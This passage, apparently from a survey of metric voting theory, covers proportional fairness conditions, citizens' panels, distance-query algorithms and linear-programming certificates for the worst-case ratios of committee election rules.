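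Kalayci and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition. For each group of at least t quotas, it adds up every voter's distances to her t nearest committee members. This total must be at most γ times the group's total distance to any set of t candidates. In the example, the large city makes up 99 quotas, so each resident's sum includes her distances to 98 members from the other city, and the committee fails the condition.

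For any constant γ, there are elections where no committee satisfies this, even if the distances are known. Suppose there are ten seats and eleven villages, each with nine voters and one candidate at the same point, and any two villages are a distance of 1 apart. The quota is 99/10, rounded up to 10. Every committee leaves one village without a member. That village's nine residents and one voter from a village with a member have a total distance of 9 to their nearest members, but only 1 to the missing candidate, a ratio of 9. With k seats and k + 1 villages of k − 1 voters, the ratio is k − 1, which exceeds any constant γ when k is large enough.

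The solution is to require more voters per seat. For some α > 1, a group must now contain αt quotas before it can claim t seats. The organiser fills k seats but promises only what a committee of about k/α would owe. The Expanding Approvals Rule then satisfies the condition with

γ = 1 + 6.70 × α/(α − 1),

which is 14.4 for α = 2. A committee of twenty, for example, carries the promises of a committee of ten, up to a factor of 14.4.

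The main steps are easiest to follow for t = 1. Let S be a group of at least α quotas, c an unelected candidate and D the group's total distance to c. Let T be the p voters in S closest to c, where p is the quota. Proportional fairness gives a voter v in T and a member w with d(v,w) ≤ ρ d(v,c), where ρ is 5.70 in Kalayci and colleagues' proof. For every voter u in S,

d(u,w) ≤ d(u,c) + d(v,c) + d(v,w) ≤ d(u,c) + (1 + ρ) d(v,c).

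The |S| − p voters outside T are all at least as far from c as v is, so d(v,c) ≤ D/(|S| − p). Adding up over S bounds the total distance to w by

D + (1 + ρ) D × |S|/(|S| − p) ≤ [1 + (1 + ρ) α/(α − 1)] × D.

The proof needs the extra voters here because, if S were no larger than T, nobody outside T would be available to limit v's distance. For larger t, the proof matches the t candidates to members one by one, each time setting aside the voters whom the matched member used up. Each member uses up only one quota, so enough voters remain for the next match. That match is always a new member because it must have used up someone in the remaining group.

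Kellerhals and Peters also find a member who used up a voter in the group, so we can put ρ = 4.24 into their proof. This lowers the guarantee for α = 2 from 14.4 to 11.5. When the distances are known, Kalayci and colleagues obtain 7.8 from a version of Greedy Capture in which a circle stops growing once its candidate has a seat. These factors are too large to show that a committee is good, but they show that no very large group is left far from every member when it could have had one nearby.

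Averaging over a group also has a drawback. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) gives an example with ten towns, each a distance of 1 from the others. Each town has ten voters, who are also the candidates. A committee of ten has two members from the first town, one from each of the next eight and none from the last. For α = 2, this committee satisfies the stronger condition with γ = 1, because any group large enough to claim a seat includes at least ten voters from other towns. Yet the last town has no member, even though its voters make up a full quota. An organiser offered such a guarantee should therefore also ask for ordinary proportional fairness, and the Expanding Approvals Rule provides both.

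Other conditions don't use averages. Under proportionally representative fairness, if a group of ℓ quotas has ℓ candidates within some distance r of all its voters, at least ℓ committee members must be within βr of someone in the group. Jerrett and Anshelevich combine this kind of proportionality with the sum cost when voters elect some of themselves, with β = 1 and r equal to the greatest distance between two people in the group. Kalayci and Kempe prove that the Expanding Approvals Rule achieves β = 3 using rankings. As before, a committee member in someone's top t places can't be much farther away than the candidates whom the whole group ranks that high.

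For the q-cost, a group of ℓ quotas may propose any ℓ candidates as a replacement committee. A committee is in the β-q-core if no such group can reduce every member's q-cost by more than a factor of β. Kellerhals and Peters prove a factor of β = 4 + √13, about 7.61, for every q at once, including q ≤ k/3, for which no rule has finite distortion.

| What a large enough group gets | Known distances | Rankings only |
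|---|---|---|
| One near member per quota of voters | 2.41 | 4.24 |
| ℓ near members for ℓ quotas with ℓ candidates near them all | 1 | 3 |
| A low q-cost, for every q | 5 | 7.61 |
| A low total distance, with two quotas per seat | 7.8 | 11.5 |

### Panels chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly needs a different kind of rule because everyone should have the same chance of a seat. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha study panels of k people drawn from a population of n and measure proportionality with the q-core. The simplest method draws k people at random and needs neither distances nor rankings. For any alternative panel P′, the expected number of people whose q-cost would fall by more than a factor of 4 is less than |P′| × n/k, the number needed to claim |P′| seats. No method that gives everyone the same chance of selection can lower this factor below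 2.

That guarantee holds only on average over draws. If half the population is at one point and half at another, the draw may take everyone from the same half, and for q = 1 the other half would have a complaint with an infinite factor. To make the guarantee hold for every possible panel, Ebadian and Micha adapt Greedy Capture so that a circle stops growing when it contains q quotas of people, and q of those people, chosen at random, join the panel. Each person still has a k/n chance of being chosen. Every panel drawn this way is in the q-core with a factor of at most 5.70, or 3.56 for q = 1. But the method needs distances, which Ebadian and Micha construct from features such as age and education.

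In experiments on two demographic datasets, plain random selection did about as well as the new method for large q. For small q, the committees it chose were nearly in the core when people were well spread out, but often had an unbounded factor when people formed tight clusters.

### What happens to the total cost

None of these conditions bounds the total distance from people to their nearest committee member relative to the best committee's total, as the four-voter election shows. An organiser who wants a low total might object that the conditions address a different problem. Ebadian and Micha reply that the panel with the lowest total can be unfair, as in the earlier election with four outliers. Their own example is more extreme. In one version of it, a panel of three represents 100 people. Two groups of 49 are 10 units apart, and two individuals are each 1,000 units from everybody else.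 The panel with the lowest total gives both individuals a seat and leaves one group of 49 without a member.

Kalayci and colleagues make a related point about groups large enough to deserve a seat. Suppose one quota of voters is very far from everyone else, and one candidate is 1% closer to them than the other candidates are. Minimizing the total distance may put that candidate on the committee, because 1% of a huge distance outweighs every difference among the remaining voters. A proportional rule can ignore the candidate, since the remote voters would hardly notice the improvement. Whether this is desirable depends on the application. For ambulance stations, shortening a very long journey by 1% may matter more than any saving on short ones.

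Under the sum cost, Jerrett and Anshelevich guarantee proportional representation with a total at most twice the minimum. Suppose one tenth of the voters are at distance 1 from all the others, and the voters elect a committee of ten from among themselves. Giving the smaller group its proportional share of one seat raises the total to 1.8 times the minimum, and similar examples with more seats approach the factor of 2. Jerrett and Anshelevich also consider the opposite fault, in which a few voters in the centre get nearly all the seats because everyone else finds them acceptable. Preventing this as well raises the factor they guarantee to 4. Their algorithms require the distances.

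From rankings alone, proportional fairness does limit the total relative to the best single candidate. Kellerhals and Peters prove this for one seat, and their argument extends to k seats. With the Droop quota, at most n/(k+1) voters are more than γ times as far from the committee as from a candidate c. Each of the others is within γ times her distance to c, so on average they show that c is within (1 + γ) times their distance to c from some member. The dissatisfied voters can reach that member through c. Since there are at least k satisfied voters for each dissatisfied one, the total is at most

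γ + (1 + γ)/k

times the total for c. With γ = 4.24 and five seats, this is 5.3, which is worse than the 3 that any committee containing the Plurality Veto winner guarantees. A low total says even less about proportionality. If 49 voters are at one candidate and 51 at another, electing the first costs only 4% more than electing the second, but it leaves a majority with a complaint that no finite factor can cover.

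## Asking voters for a few distances

In this section, a voter's cost is her distance to the nearest committee member. An organiser can avoid the impossibility for this cost by accepting a weaker guarantee, which either compares the committee with the best single candidate or protects only large groups. Alternatively, the organiser can keep the comparison with the best committee and supplement the rankings with a few distance queries. In a distance query, the organiser asks one voter for her actual distance to one candidate.

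There are two ways to count queries. The per-voter count is the largest number of questions any one voter has to answer, and the total count is the number asked across all voters. Asking 100,000 voters one question each is easy for the voters but a lot of work for the organiser. A procedure with 45 queries in total is little work for the organiser, even if one person has to answer several.

Two queries are enough in the election with four voters and three seats. When each voter is at her favourite candidate, voter 1's distance to X2 is the gap g between the two X's, and voter 3's distance to Y2 is the gap h between the two Y's. Leaving out one candidate from the closer pair then gives the lowest possible total. One query is not enough, because if g is 1 kilometre, h could still be 10 metres or 100 kilometres. Whether the committee leaves out an X or a Y, its total could be 100 times the lowest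 possible.

The organiser can use the ballots to choose which distances to ask for. In the earlier example with eight people in two halves of two pairs each, the rankings did not reveal which person, r, was far from everyone else. Suppose the organiser asks one person for her distance to a member of the other pair in her half. If the distance is large, r is in that half, and if it is small, r is in the other. A second query, for the distance between the two members of a pair in r's half, identifies r's pair. The organiser can then seat both members of that pair, one member of the other pair in their half and one person from the other half. Larger versions of this example, with 2^(k−1) people, take k − 2 queries. Burkhardt and colleagues prove that any finite guarantee requires a number of queries that grows in proportion to k.

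### Seating the farthest person

Burkhardt and colleagues study elections in which the voters elect k of themselves. For the maximum cost, they adapt a clustering method that Gonzalez published in 1985.

1. Seat any person.
2. Assign everyone to the member she ranks highest. Ask each member for her distance to the person she ranks lowest among those assigned to her.
3. Seat the person with the largest of these distances, and return to step 2 until all k seats are full.

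The maximum cost is at most twice the optimum, by the same argument as in the earlier two-seat version. Let r be the maximum cost under the best committee O. If the k elected people have k different nearest members in O, then every member of O is within r of an elected person, so everyone is within 2r of an elected person. Otherwise, two elected people share a nearest member of O, so they are at most 2r apart. The later of the two was chosen as the person farthest from those already elected, so everyone was already within 2r of an elected person.

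A round that starts with j members already seated takes at most j queries. Filling k seats therefore takes at most 1 + 2 + … + (k−1) = k(k−1)/2 queries, or 45 for ten seats, regardless of the number of voters. Even with all the distances, no polynomial-time procedure can guarantee an approximation factor below 2 unless P = NP.

### Skipping some of the questions

Burkhardt and colleagues also show that 2k queries are enough for a factor of 4. The saving comes from members whose answers the organiser can bound without asking. Suppose member p has already given her distance to q, the farthest person assigned to her. Let u be another member, and w the farthest person assigned to u. If q ranks w at least as high as p, the organiser can skip u, because

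d(u,w) ≤ d(p,w) ≤ d(p,q) + d(q,w) ≤ 2d(p,q).

The first step holds because w prefers u to p. For example, suppose two members are at 0 and 20 on a line, and two other people are at 9 and 11. The member at 0 reports a distance of 9 to her farthest person. That person is closer to the person at 11 than to the member at 0, so the member at 20 doesn't need to answer.

The procedure keeps a list of members who have answered. In each round, it finds the largest distance on the list, seats the person at that distance and removes the member who reported it from the list. It then goes through the members not on the list, one at a time. It skips a member if the test above allows this for at least one person on the list. Otherwise, it asks her and adds her to the list.

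Every skipped distance is at most twice some distance on the list, so whoever wins a seat is at least half as far from the committee as the farthest person. This changes only the last step of the previous proof. When two elected people share a member of O, the later one was at most 2r from the committee, so everybody else was at most 4r from it.

The number of queries depends on how long each answer stays valid. Suppose u is the member with the largest distance on the list, so her farthest person w wins the next seat. Let p be another member on the list, with farthest person q. The answer d(p,q) becomes invalid only if q is closer to w than to p. If u joined the list after p, the organiser could not skip u under the test, so q ranks p above w. If p joined after u, the organiser could not skip p, so w ranks u above q. Since u's distance was the largest on the list, this gives d(p,q) ≤ d(u,w)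 ≤ d(w,q). In both cases q is no closer to w than to p, so the answer stays valid until q wins a seat. At most k answers become invalid this way and at most k remain at the end, which gives 2k queries, or 20 for ten seats. Burkhardt and colleagues leave open whether a factor below 4 is possible with fewer than order k² queries.

Both procedures use people's rankings of one another. If the candidates are not voters, nobody can supply a candidate's ranking of the voters, so the organiser has to find the farthest voter by asking the voters. Pulyassary and Swamy do this with at most one question per voter in each round, and then seat the farthest voter's favourite. Each voter answers at most k questions. The factor is 3, one more than before, because the farthest voter may be up to r away from her favourite.

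### Reserved seats

Gadekar and colleagues add minimum quotas for demographic groups, again for voters who elect some of themselves. They first reserve each seat for one group and leave any extra seats open to everyone. They then run the farthest-first procedure without quotas and record the order in which people win seats. To form the final committee, they take only the first ℓ of these people and replace each with someone nearby who is eligible for a different reserved seat. Anyone eligible can fill the remaining seats.

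Let C(ℓ) be the greatest distance from any person to the nearest of the first ℓ, and let M(ℓ) be the smallest distance within which all ℓ replacements are possible. The final committee has a maximum cost of at most C(ℓ) + M(ℓ). Among the committees that meet the quotas, take one with the lowest maximum cost, and call that cost r. Let ℓ be the largest number for which the first ℓ people have different nearest members in this committee. Each of these people can be replaced by her nearest member, who is within distance r, so M(ℓ) ≤ r. The earlier argument gives C(ℓ) ≤ 2r, so the final committee's maximum cost is at most 3r.

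The organiser does not know this ℓ but can try every possible value. The rankings show the nearest eligible person in each group, so only about k² distances matter, and 2k² queries are enough. For ten seats, that is 200 queries.

To save queries, Gadekar and colleagues start from the 2k-query procedure, for which C(ℓ) ≤ 4r at the right ℓ. As ℓ grows, C(ℓ) never rises and M(ℓ) never falls, so the condition 4M(ℓ) ≤ C(ℓ) switches from true to false at most once, and binary search finds the switch. If the condition holds at the right ℓ, the last ℓ where it holds has C(ℓ) ≤ 4r and M(ℓ) ≤ C(ℓ)/4 ≤ r. If it fails at the right ℓ, the first ℓ where it fails has M(ℓ) ≤ r and C(ℓ) < 4M(ℓ) ≤ 4r. In either case, one of the two committees next to the switch is within a factor of 5 of the best. The search uses on the order of k log² k queries.

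### Lowering the total cost

The farthest-first procedure can do badly on the total cost. In the earlier example, with 10,000 people at 0, another 10,000 at 1, one at 101, and two seats, the procedure always seats the person at 101, so the total is 10,000 when it could be 100. For any committee, the total cost is between the maximum cost and n times the maximum cost, so being within a factor of 2 of the best maximum guarantees only being within a factor of 2n of the best total.

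A random choice works much better. Arthur and Vassilvitskii's 2007 method draws the first member at random, then draws each new member with probability proportional to that person's distance from the committee so far. If the first member is at 0 in this example, the people at 1 have a combined distance of 10,000 and the outlier has a distance of 101. The second seat therefore goes to the outlier only 1% of the time, and the expected total is about 200. As Pulyassary and Swamy explain, the expected total is always at most 4(ln k + 2) times the optimum, or about 17 times the optimum for ten seats. Each voter answers one question per round, so at most k in total.

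Burkhardt and colleagues avoid asking everyone by dividing the people assigned to each member into rings, using only that member's ranking. The outermost ring contains the farthest person, the next ring contains two people, the next four, and so on. One query per ring gives a rough distance for everybody in it, and each person's chance of being drawn is then at least half what it would be with exact distances. They state that order k⁴ log⁵ n queries are enough to keep the total cost within a constant factor of the minimum. Pulyassary and Swamy object that this method elects more than k members. Burkhardt and colleagues also prove that a constant factor requires at least order k + log log n queries, so for the total cost the number of queries has to grow with the electorate, though perhaps very slowly.

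Pulyassary and Swamy elect exactly k members and cover the sum of the t largest individual costs for every t. Drawing people in proportion to distance fails when t is small. In the example above, the best committee for the maximum cost (t = 1) includes the outlier, but the draw usually misses her. The remedy uses the fact that, for costs c₁, …, cₙ and any number ρ ≥ 0,

sum of the t largest costs ≤ tρ + Σᵢ max(cᵢ − ρ, 0),

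with equality when ρ is the t-th largest cost. The right-hand side is again a sum over voters, so each person's chance of a seat can depend on how far her distance exceeds an allowance. The allowance is twice the t-th largest cost under the best committee. Here that makes it 2, and if the first member is at 0 or 1, only the outlier exceeds it, so she is certain to win the second seat.

The organiser doesn't know the right allowance, but the farthest-first procedure gives a rough scale, and about log t guesses cover the possibilities. For each guess, the version with the fewest total queries measures distances from the members' side. A binary search through a member's ranking finds everyone within a given radius in about log n queries, and about log n radii, each double the last, are enough. With order k members in each of order k rounds, the total is order k² log t log² n queries. The draws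 produce up to 125 × k people. The organiser then asks for all the distances among them and chooses k of them using a method for known distances.

These mechanisms are randomized and reach their constant factor only with some probability, which repetition can raise. The constants are also large. For ten seats, the last step alone may need the distances among 1,250 people, or about 780,000 queries, and the proof gives a factor of about 1,100 if the method for known distances has a factor of 5. A variant that asks each voter roughly k log(min{t, n/t}) questions, ignoring smaller factors, has a factor of about 185. Another reduces the number of questions per voter to order log k log n, but its stated factor is over 600,000, which Pulyassary and Swamy say they did not try to lower. For total distance, Arthur and Vassilvitskii's simpler method has a better proven guarantee than any of these for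 every committee of realistic size, since 4(ln k + 2) is about 26 for 100 seats.

### Voters and candidates on a line

Fotakis and colleagues study deterministic rules for elections in which the candidates need not be voters, and they assume that everyone lies on a line. They first show that k − 3 queries cannot give any finite guarantee. Their example has k − 1 pairs of candidates, with the pairs far from one another and a voter at each candidate. The two candidates are far apart in one pair and close together in every other pair. A good committee needs both members of the first pair and one member of each of the others. The ballots are the same whichever pair is the one far apart, and each query can rule out only one pair, so at least two possibilities remain after k − 3 queries.

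They add that asking about voters' top few choices would not help. If each candidate is replaced with a tight cluster of candidates, the top choices on every ballot are at almost the same point. Voters therefore have to give distances to candidates they rank much lower.

Their main rule starts with the leftmost and rightmost candidates ranked first by at least one voter, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from the committee. Between two neighbouring members, the ballots show where voters switch from preferring the left one to preferring the right one. The farthest candidate in that gap is next to the switch, and can be identified from at most three distances between candidates. Each new member creates two gaps to examine, so the rule needs at most 6k − 15 such distances for k seats, or 45 for ten. Fotakis and colleagues also show how to work out each distance from at most six answers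 when the organiser can question only voters.

The largest distance from any voter to the elected committee is at most 5r, where r is the smallest achievable by any committee. Every voter is within r of her favourite and within r of some member of the optimal committee O. If two voters are within r of the same member of O, their favourites are at most 4r apart. By the farthest-first argument, every favourite is then within 4r of the elected committee, so every voter is within 5r. For the total distance, this guarantees only a factor of 5n.

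To reach a factor of 5 for the total as well, Fotakis and colleagues divide the line into intervals and repeatedly split the one with the largest product of length and number of supporters. They keep only the candidates at the ends of the final intervals (or all those in an interval with three or fewer) and choose the best committee from them. This takes order k log n queries, but the limit on the number of intervals is 7k(log₂(5nk) + 2), which is about 1,230 for ten seats and 1,000 voters. With 30 candidates, measuring the 29 distances between neighbours is much simpler and gives a factor of 3 for both the total and the maximum. The refined rule is useful only if there are very many candidates.

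| Procedure | Cost | Queries | Factor | Voters must be the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest-first | Maximum | k(k−1)/2 in total | 2 | Yes |
| Farthest-first with skipping, Burkhardt and colleagues | Maximum | 2k in total | 4 | Yes |
| Farthest voter's favourite, Pulyassary and Swamy | Maximum | k per voter | 3 | No |
| Reserved seats, Gadekar and colleagues | Maximum | 2k² in total | 3 | Yes |
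| Reserved seats with binary search | Maximum | Order k log² k in total | 5 | Yes |
| Drawing in proportion to distance | Total | k per voter | 4(ln k + 2), expected | Yes |
| Drawing with an allowance, Pulyassary and Swamy | t largest | Order k² log t log² n in total | Constant | Yes |
| Farthest-first on a line, Fotakis and colleagues | Maximum | 6k − 15 candidate distances | 5 | No |
| Splitting intervals on a line | Total | Order k log n in total | 5 | No |

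### Known distances between candidates

An organiser who knows the distances between the candidates doesn't have to ask voters for any. Anshelevich and Zhu showed that, in any metric, using these distances to choose the committee as if each voter stood at her favourite candidate's position keeps the total cost within a factor of 3 of the optimum.

*Group-Fair Metric Distortion of Facility Assignment Problems* (Voudouris, 2026) uses the same metric model for a population made up of several groups, such as neighbourhoods, when the organiser doesn't know who belongs to which. The aim is to keep the total cost of the worst-off group low. Let W be the committee that would be best if every voter stood at their favourite, and let O be the best committee for the worst-off group. Moving a group's members to their favourites adds at most the group's total cost under O. The cost from there to W is at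 most 2 SC(O), even summed over all voters. With G groups, SC(O) is at most G times the worst-off group's total under O, so the worst-off group's total under W is at most 2G + 1 times that under O.

No rule with this information can guarantee a factor below 2G + 1. If the organiser also knows every voter's distances, the factor is still G, so with many groups most of the loss comes from not knowing the groups. With two groups, the factors are 5 and 2. Approximating W within a factor ρ raises the bound to 2ρG + 1. Without groups, the same steps give a bound of 1 + 2ρ for the ordinary total cost. With the approximation factor of 2.613 that Burkhardt and colleagues cite, that bound is 6.23, slightly below Anshelevich and Zhu's 6.35.

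### Ballots with thresholds

On a threshold ballot, a voter lists every candidate who meets a fixed standard, and several thresholds let her sort the candidates into levels. Latifian and colleagues analysed these ballots for committees in October 2026. Their model gives each voter utilities that add up to 1 instead of metric distances, and the distortion is the highest possible total utility divided by that of the elected committee.

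With m candidates and s thresholds, their deterministic rule has distortion at most 2(2m)^(1/s). With 30 candidates, this bound is 120 for one threshold, 15.5 for two and 5.6 for four. In the two-threshold case, each voter sorts the candidates into three groups: those who account for at least 13% of her total utility, those who account for at least 1.7% but less than 13%, and the rest.

The rule counts each utility as the lower end of its level and elects the committee with the highest total score. The proof is short when a voter's utility for a committee is the sum of her utilities for its members. Let δ = (2m)^(1/s) be the ratio between neighbouring thresholds, so that the lowest threshold is 1/(2m), and let V be the winning committee's score. The rule underestimates utilities above the lowest threshold by at most a factor of δ, so these contribute at most δV to the optimal committee's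 utility. Utilities below the threshold contribute at most nk/(2m) across all n voters. Each voter has at least half her utility above the lowest threshold, so all m candidates together score at least n/(2δ), and the best k of them score at least k/m of that. Therefore V is at least nk/(2δm), and the contribution from below the threshold is also at most δV. The optimal committee's utility is then at most 2δV. Since V never exceeds the elected committee's true utility, the optimum is at most 2δ times that utility.

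The same bound holds if voters care only about their favourite member or their best few. A lottery that elects a random committee half the time lowers the bound to 2 min{m^(1/(s+1)), m/k}, which is about 11 for 30 candidates, three seats and one threshold. But neither bound gives a finite factor for distances, because a committee can provide nearly all the possible utility and still be many times farther from the voters than the best committee, if the best committee is very close to them.

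### Can voters report a distance?

Residents can usually report their distance to a facility, because they can look up the travel time. But if the organiser has everyone's address, a computer can work out all the distances, and there is no need to limit the number of queries. The procedures above are most useful when each distance takes effort to obtain, for instance through an interview or a trial journey. If the possible sites are public, the organiser may only need to measure the distances between them.

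The metric model assumes a common scale, which is harder to obtain for political opinions because one voter's "7" may be another's "3". Fotakis and colleagues say that ranking candidates is arguably much easier than giving each one an exact number, but they don't test this on voters. Pulyassary and Swamy suggest that a voter may find it easier to say which candidates are within a given distance of her. One of their methods can use answers to such questions, but it first needs a rough idea of the scale, which is harder to get from those answers. Knowing the candidates' positions doesn't remove the difficulty in politics, since somebody still has to place the candidates on a scale.

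Voters can give approximate distances. Burkhardt and colleagues prove that if each new member is at least a fraction β as far from the committee as the farthest person, the factor for the maximum cost is 2/β. Suppose every answer is between half and twice the true distance. The person with the largest reported distance is then at least a quarter as far away as the farthest person, so the basic farthest-first procedure still guarantees a factor of 8.

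Deliberate exaggeration is a more serious problem, because a procedure with few queries relies heavily on each answer. In the four-voter election, voter 1 can keep both X's on the committee by overstating her distance to X2. The procedures also have to go back to voters repeatedly, because each question depends on earlier answers. With a threshold ballot, every voter answers the same question at once, so each answer matters less, and the organiser can print the question on the same form as the ranking.

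## Computing the worst-case ratio for a given set of ballots

Once people have voted, an organiser can calculate a committee's worst-case ratio for the actual ballots. This ratio may be far below the rule's distortion. For example, no rule has finite distortion for the nearest-member cost with three or more seats. But if the number of different first choices among the voters is no more than the number of seats, a committee that includes all of these candidates gives every voter the lowest possible cost in any metric, so its ratio is 1.

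### The linear program

To compare an elected committee W with a rival committee O, we look for the distances that make W as bad as possible relative to O. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown distances. Goel and colleagues describe it for single candidates, and it needs few changes for committees.

1. The unknowns are the n × m distances d(i,x), none of them negative.
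2. If voter i ranks x above y, then d(i,x) ≤ d(i,y).
3. The four-point inequality holds for all pairs of voters and candidates.
4. The total cost of O is 1.
5. Subject to all this, we maximize the total cost of W.

Fixing the cost of O at 1 does not affect the result, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The largest answer over all rivals is W's worst ratio on these ballots.

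The sum cost is already a weighted sum of distances. The q-cost is one too, because a voter's ballot shows which member is her q-th nearest, and her cost is her distance to that member. Without the ballot, the q-th smallest of several unknown distances would not be a weighted sum. The maximum cost requires one program per voter, which maximizes her cost for W while keeping every voter's cost for O at or below 1.

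For total costs, voters with identical ballots can share one set of unknowns. If we replace their distances with the group's average, both totals stay the same, and the new distances still satisfy the rankings and the four-point inequality. The 60/40 election therefore needs four unknowns instead of 200. An organiser who has also asked for some distances can add the ratios between them as constraints, for instance that one distance is three times another.

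### When the program has no maximum

If the cost of W can grow without limit while the cost of O stays at 1, the program is unbounded and the ratio is infinite. By a standard fact about linear programs, some distances consistent with the ballots then give O a cost of zero and W a positive cost. Adding any positive multiple of these distances to a solution keeps the cost of O at 1 and raises the cost of W.

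In the election with four voters and three seats, this happens for every committee under the nearest-member cost. On other ballots it may happen for some committees and not others, so the calculation can still help an organiser choose. Software can also report the distances responsible, so the organiser can judge whether they are plausible.

### How many rivals to check

Computing a committee's worst-case ratio against the single-candidate baseline takes at most m programs, one for each candidate. Comparing it with other committees instead takes one program for each possible rival committee, or about 30 million programs with 30 candidates and 10 seats.

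Finding the committee with the lowest worst-case ratio means comparing every committee with every other, but the search can abandon a committee as soon as one comparison gives it a higher ratio than the lowest worst-case ratio found so far. If each program takes a second and the search abandons nothing, the computation takes about four hours for ten candidates and three seats (14,280 programs), about three days for twelve candidates and four seats, and more than three months for fifteen candidates and five seats.

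For the sum cost, the shortcut used in the Plurality Veto example gives an upper bound. If every elected candidate's total is at most ρ times every outsider's, for some ρ ≥ 1, then W's total is at most ρ times O's. Finding ρ takes only k(m − k) single-candidate programs, or 200 for 10 seats and 30 candidates, and the resulting bound holds against all 30 million rival committees.

With one seat, the full search takes one program per ordered pair of candidates. Goel and colleagues proposed this search as a voting rule and conjectured that its distortion is 3. The later proof that some candidate always achieves 3 confirmed this. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, show that the extra calculation can be worthwhile, because on some ballots the rule of Gkatzelis and colleagues elects a candidate whose worst ratio is almost 3 when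 another candidate's is close to 1.

### A certificate for the 60/40 election

Whenever the maximum is finite, anyone can prove it by multiplying some of the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them, without having to trust the software that solved the program. In the 60/40 election, let A stand for a voter who prefers a, and B for one who prefers b. Three inequalities are enough to show that a's total is at most 7/3 of b's.

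| Inequality | Multiply by |
|---|---|
| d(B,a) ≤ d(B,b) + d(A,b) + d(A,a) | 40 |
| d(A,a) ≤ d(A,b) | 100 |
| 0 ≤ d(B,b) | 53⅓ |

Adding these and cancelling 40 d(A,a) from both sides gives

60 d(A,a) + 40 d(B,a) ≤ 140 d(A,b) + 93⅓ d(B,b) = 7/3 × (60 d(A,b) + 40 d(B,b)).

The left side is a's total, and the bracket on the right is b's. The multipliers solve a second linear program, the dual, which minimizes the bound provable this way. They also show the worst layout, because every inequality with a positive multiplier must hold with equality there. Equality in the second row puts A's voters at equal distances from a and b, and equality in the third puts B's voters at b.

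### Certificates as flows

*An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) turns the search for multipliers into a routing problem on a grid with a row for each voter and a column for each candidate. One unit of flow starts in the winner's column of every row and has to reach the rival's column. Within a row, flow can move from a candidate to anyone the voter ranks lower. It can also move between rows in the same column. Each voter's total is the flow that arrives in the rival's column in her row, plus any flow that enters or leaves her row in other columns. The highest total for any voter is an upper bound on the ratio.

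In the 60/40 election, the forty supporters of b send their units to the sixty supporters of a, who receive 2/3 of a unit each. Each supporter of a then moves 5/3 units from a to b, so her charge is 5/3 + 2/3 = 7/3. Each supporter of b has a charge of 1.

Kempe uses flows to obtain bounds from chains of preferences. If at least a fraction p of the voters prefer w to y, and at least p prefer y to x, then w's total is at most (2/p + 1) times x's. Suppose only 30% prefer w to x, but 60% prefer w to y and 60% prefer y to x. The head-to-head formula gives a bound of 5.67, while the chain gives 4.33. Using longer chains, Kempe shows that the distortion of the Schulze rule, which many organisations use, grows in proportion to √m.

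The flow method also works for committees under the q-cost. Each unit of flow starts at the voter's q-th nearest member of W and must end at one of some voter's q nearest members of O. A move between two voters' rows uses the four-point inequality with a member of O, and we can charge it to their costs only if that member is among the q nearest for both. When q is above k/2, every two voters share such a member, so flow can move between any two rows, but for smaller q, flow can get stuck. In the four-voter election, suppose W leaves out Y1 and O leaves out X2. Voter 3's unit starts at Y2, but her nearest member of O is Y1, whom she ranks above Y2. No other voter's nearest member of O is Y1, so the unit can't leave her row, and there is no finite bound.

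### One number per candidate

For single winners, a much smaller program is enough. Charikar and Ramakrishnan introduced the idea in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021). Let o be the best candidate and write x_c for the distance from candidate c to o. If voter v ranks a above b, then

x_a ≤ d(v,a) + d(v,o) ≤ d(v,b) + d(v,o) ≤ x_b + 2d(v,o),

so d(v,o) is at least (x_a − x_b)/2. This gives a minimum for the voter's distance to o. There is also a maximum for how much farther away any candidate c can be. If b is c or anyone the voter ranks below c, then d(v,c) ≤ d(v,b) ≤ d(v,o) + x_b.

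Given the ballots and the values x_c, a biased metric places each voter as close to o as possible and makes her distance to every other candidate exceed her distance to o by as much as possible. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that these distances form a metric consistent with the ballots. No other metric with the same x_c gives a higher ratio, because the biased one has the smallest total distance to o and the largest excess over that total for every other candidate. The worst case therefore depends on only one number per candidate, x_c. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) uses this reduction to prove distortion below 3 for a lottery for the first time.

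The table for the three-voter election in the first section is an example, with c as the best candidate and a and b each 2 away from c. Voter 2 ranks b, c, a. Since she ranks b above c, she must be at least 1 away from c. She ranks a last, so a can be 2 farther from her than c is, at distance 3. The same steps for the other two voters give the rest of the table.

*The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) uses these minimum and maximum distances to build a faster linear program. With 201 voters and 15 candidates, the program has about 51,000 constraints, compared with about 8.4 million four-point inequalities. Finding a lottery's worst ratio against all 15 candidates took about 20 seconds on one processor core. The program also works for a committee against the single-candidate baseline if we replace each voter's distance to the winner with her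 q-cost. The q-cost may depend on different committee members for different voters, because the minimum and maximum hold for each voter separately.

Biased metrics aren't enough to find the worst-case ratio when the rival is a committee. As Cai and colleagues note, no voter in a biased metric is closer to any other candidate than to o. Under the nearest-member cost, a committee that includes o therefore can't do better than o alone, so comparing W with the best committee is the same as comparing it with the best single candidate. In the four-voter election, only one voter prefers the missing candidate to the whole committee, so by Peters's bound no biased metric gives a ratio above 5/3, but the true worst-case ratio is infinite. Finding it requires the full program, which allows layouts where different voters are close to different members of the rival committee.

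### Ballots that stop after t names

Many elections let voters rank only their first few choices. The linear program can handle this by dropping the constraints that compare candidates a voter didn't list. This can raise the worst-case ratio but can't lower it.

For ballots with two names, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, replace the program with an exact formula. Let T be the fraction of ballots that name candidate w, let F(c) be the fraction that put c first, and let P(w,c) be the fraction that show a preference for w over c. Then with at least three candidates, w's worst ratio is

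1 + 2 × max{ (1 − T)/T, (1 − P(w,c))/(1 − F(c)) },

where c can be any rival. Take the five ballots from the Plurality Veto example (abcd twice, bacd, cdba and dcba). With full rankings, b has the lowest worst ratio, 7/3, and a has 2.5. If the ballots stop after two names, a still has 2.5 but b rises to 3.67, because the last two voters can no longer show that they prefer b to a. The best choice on these ballots is then a, not b.

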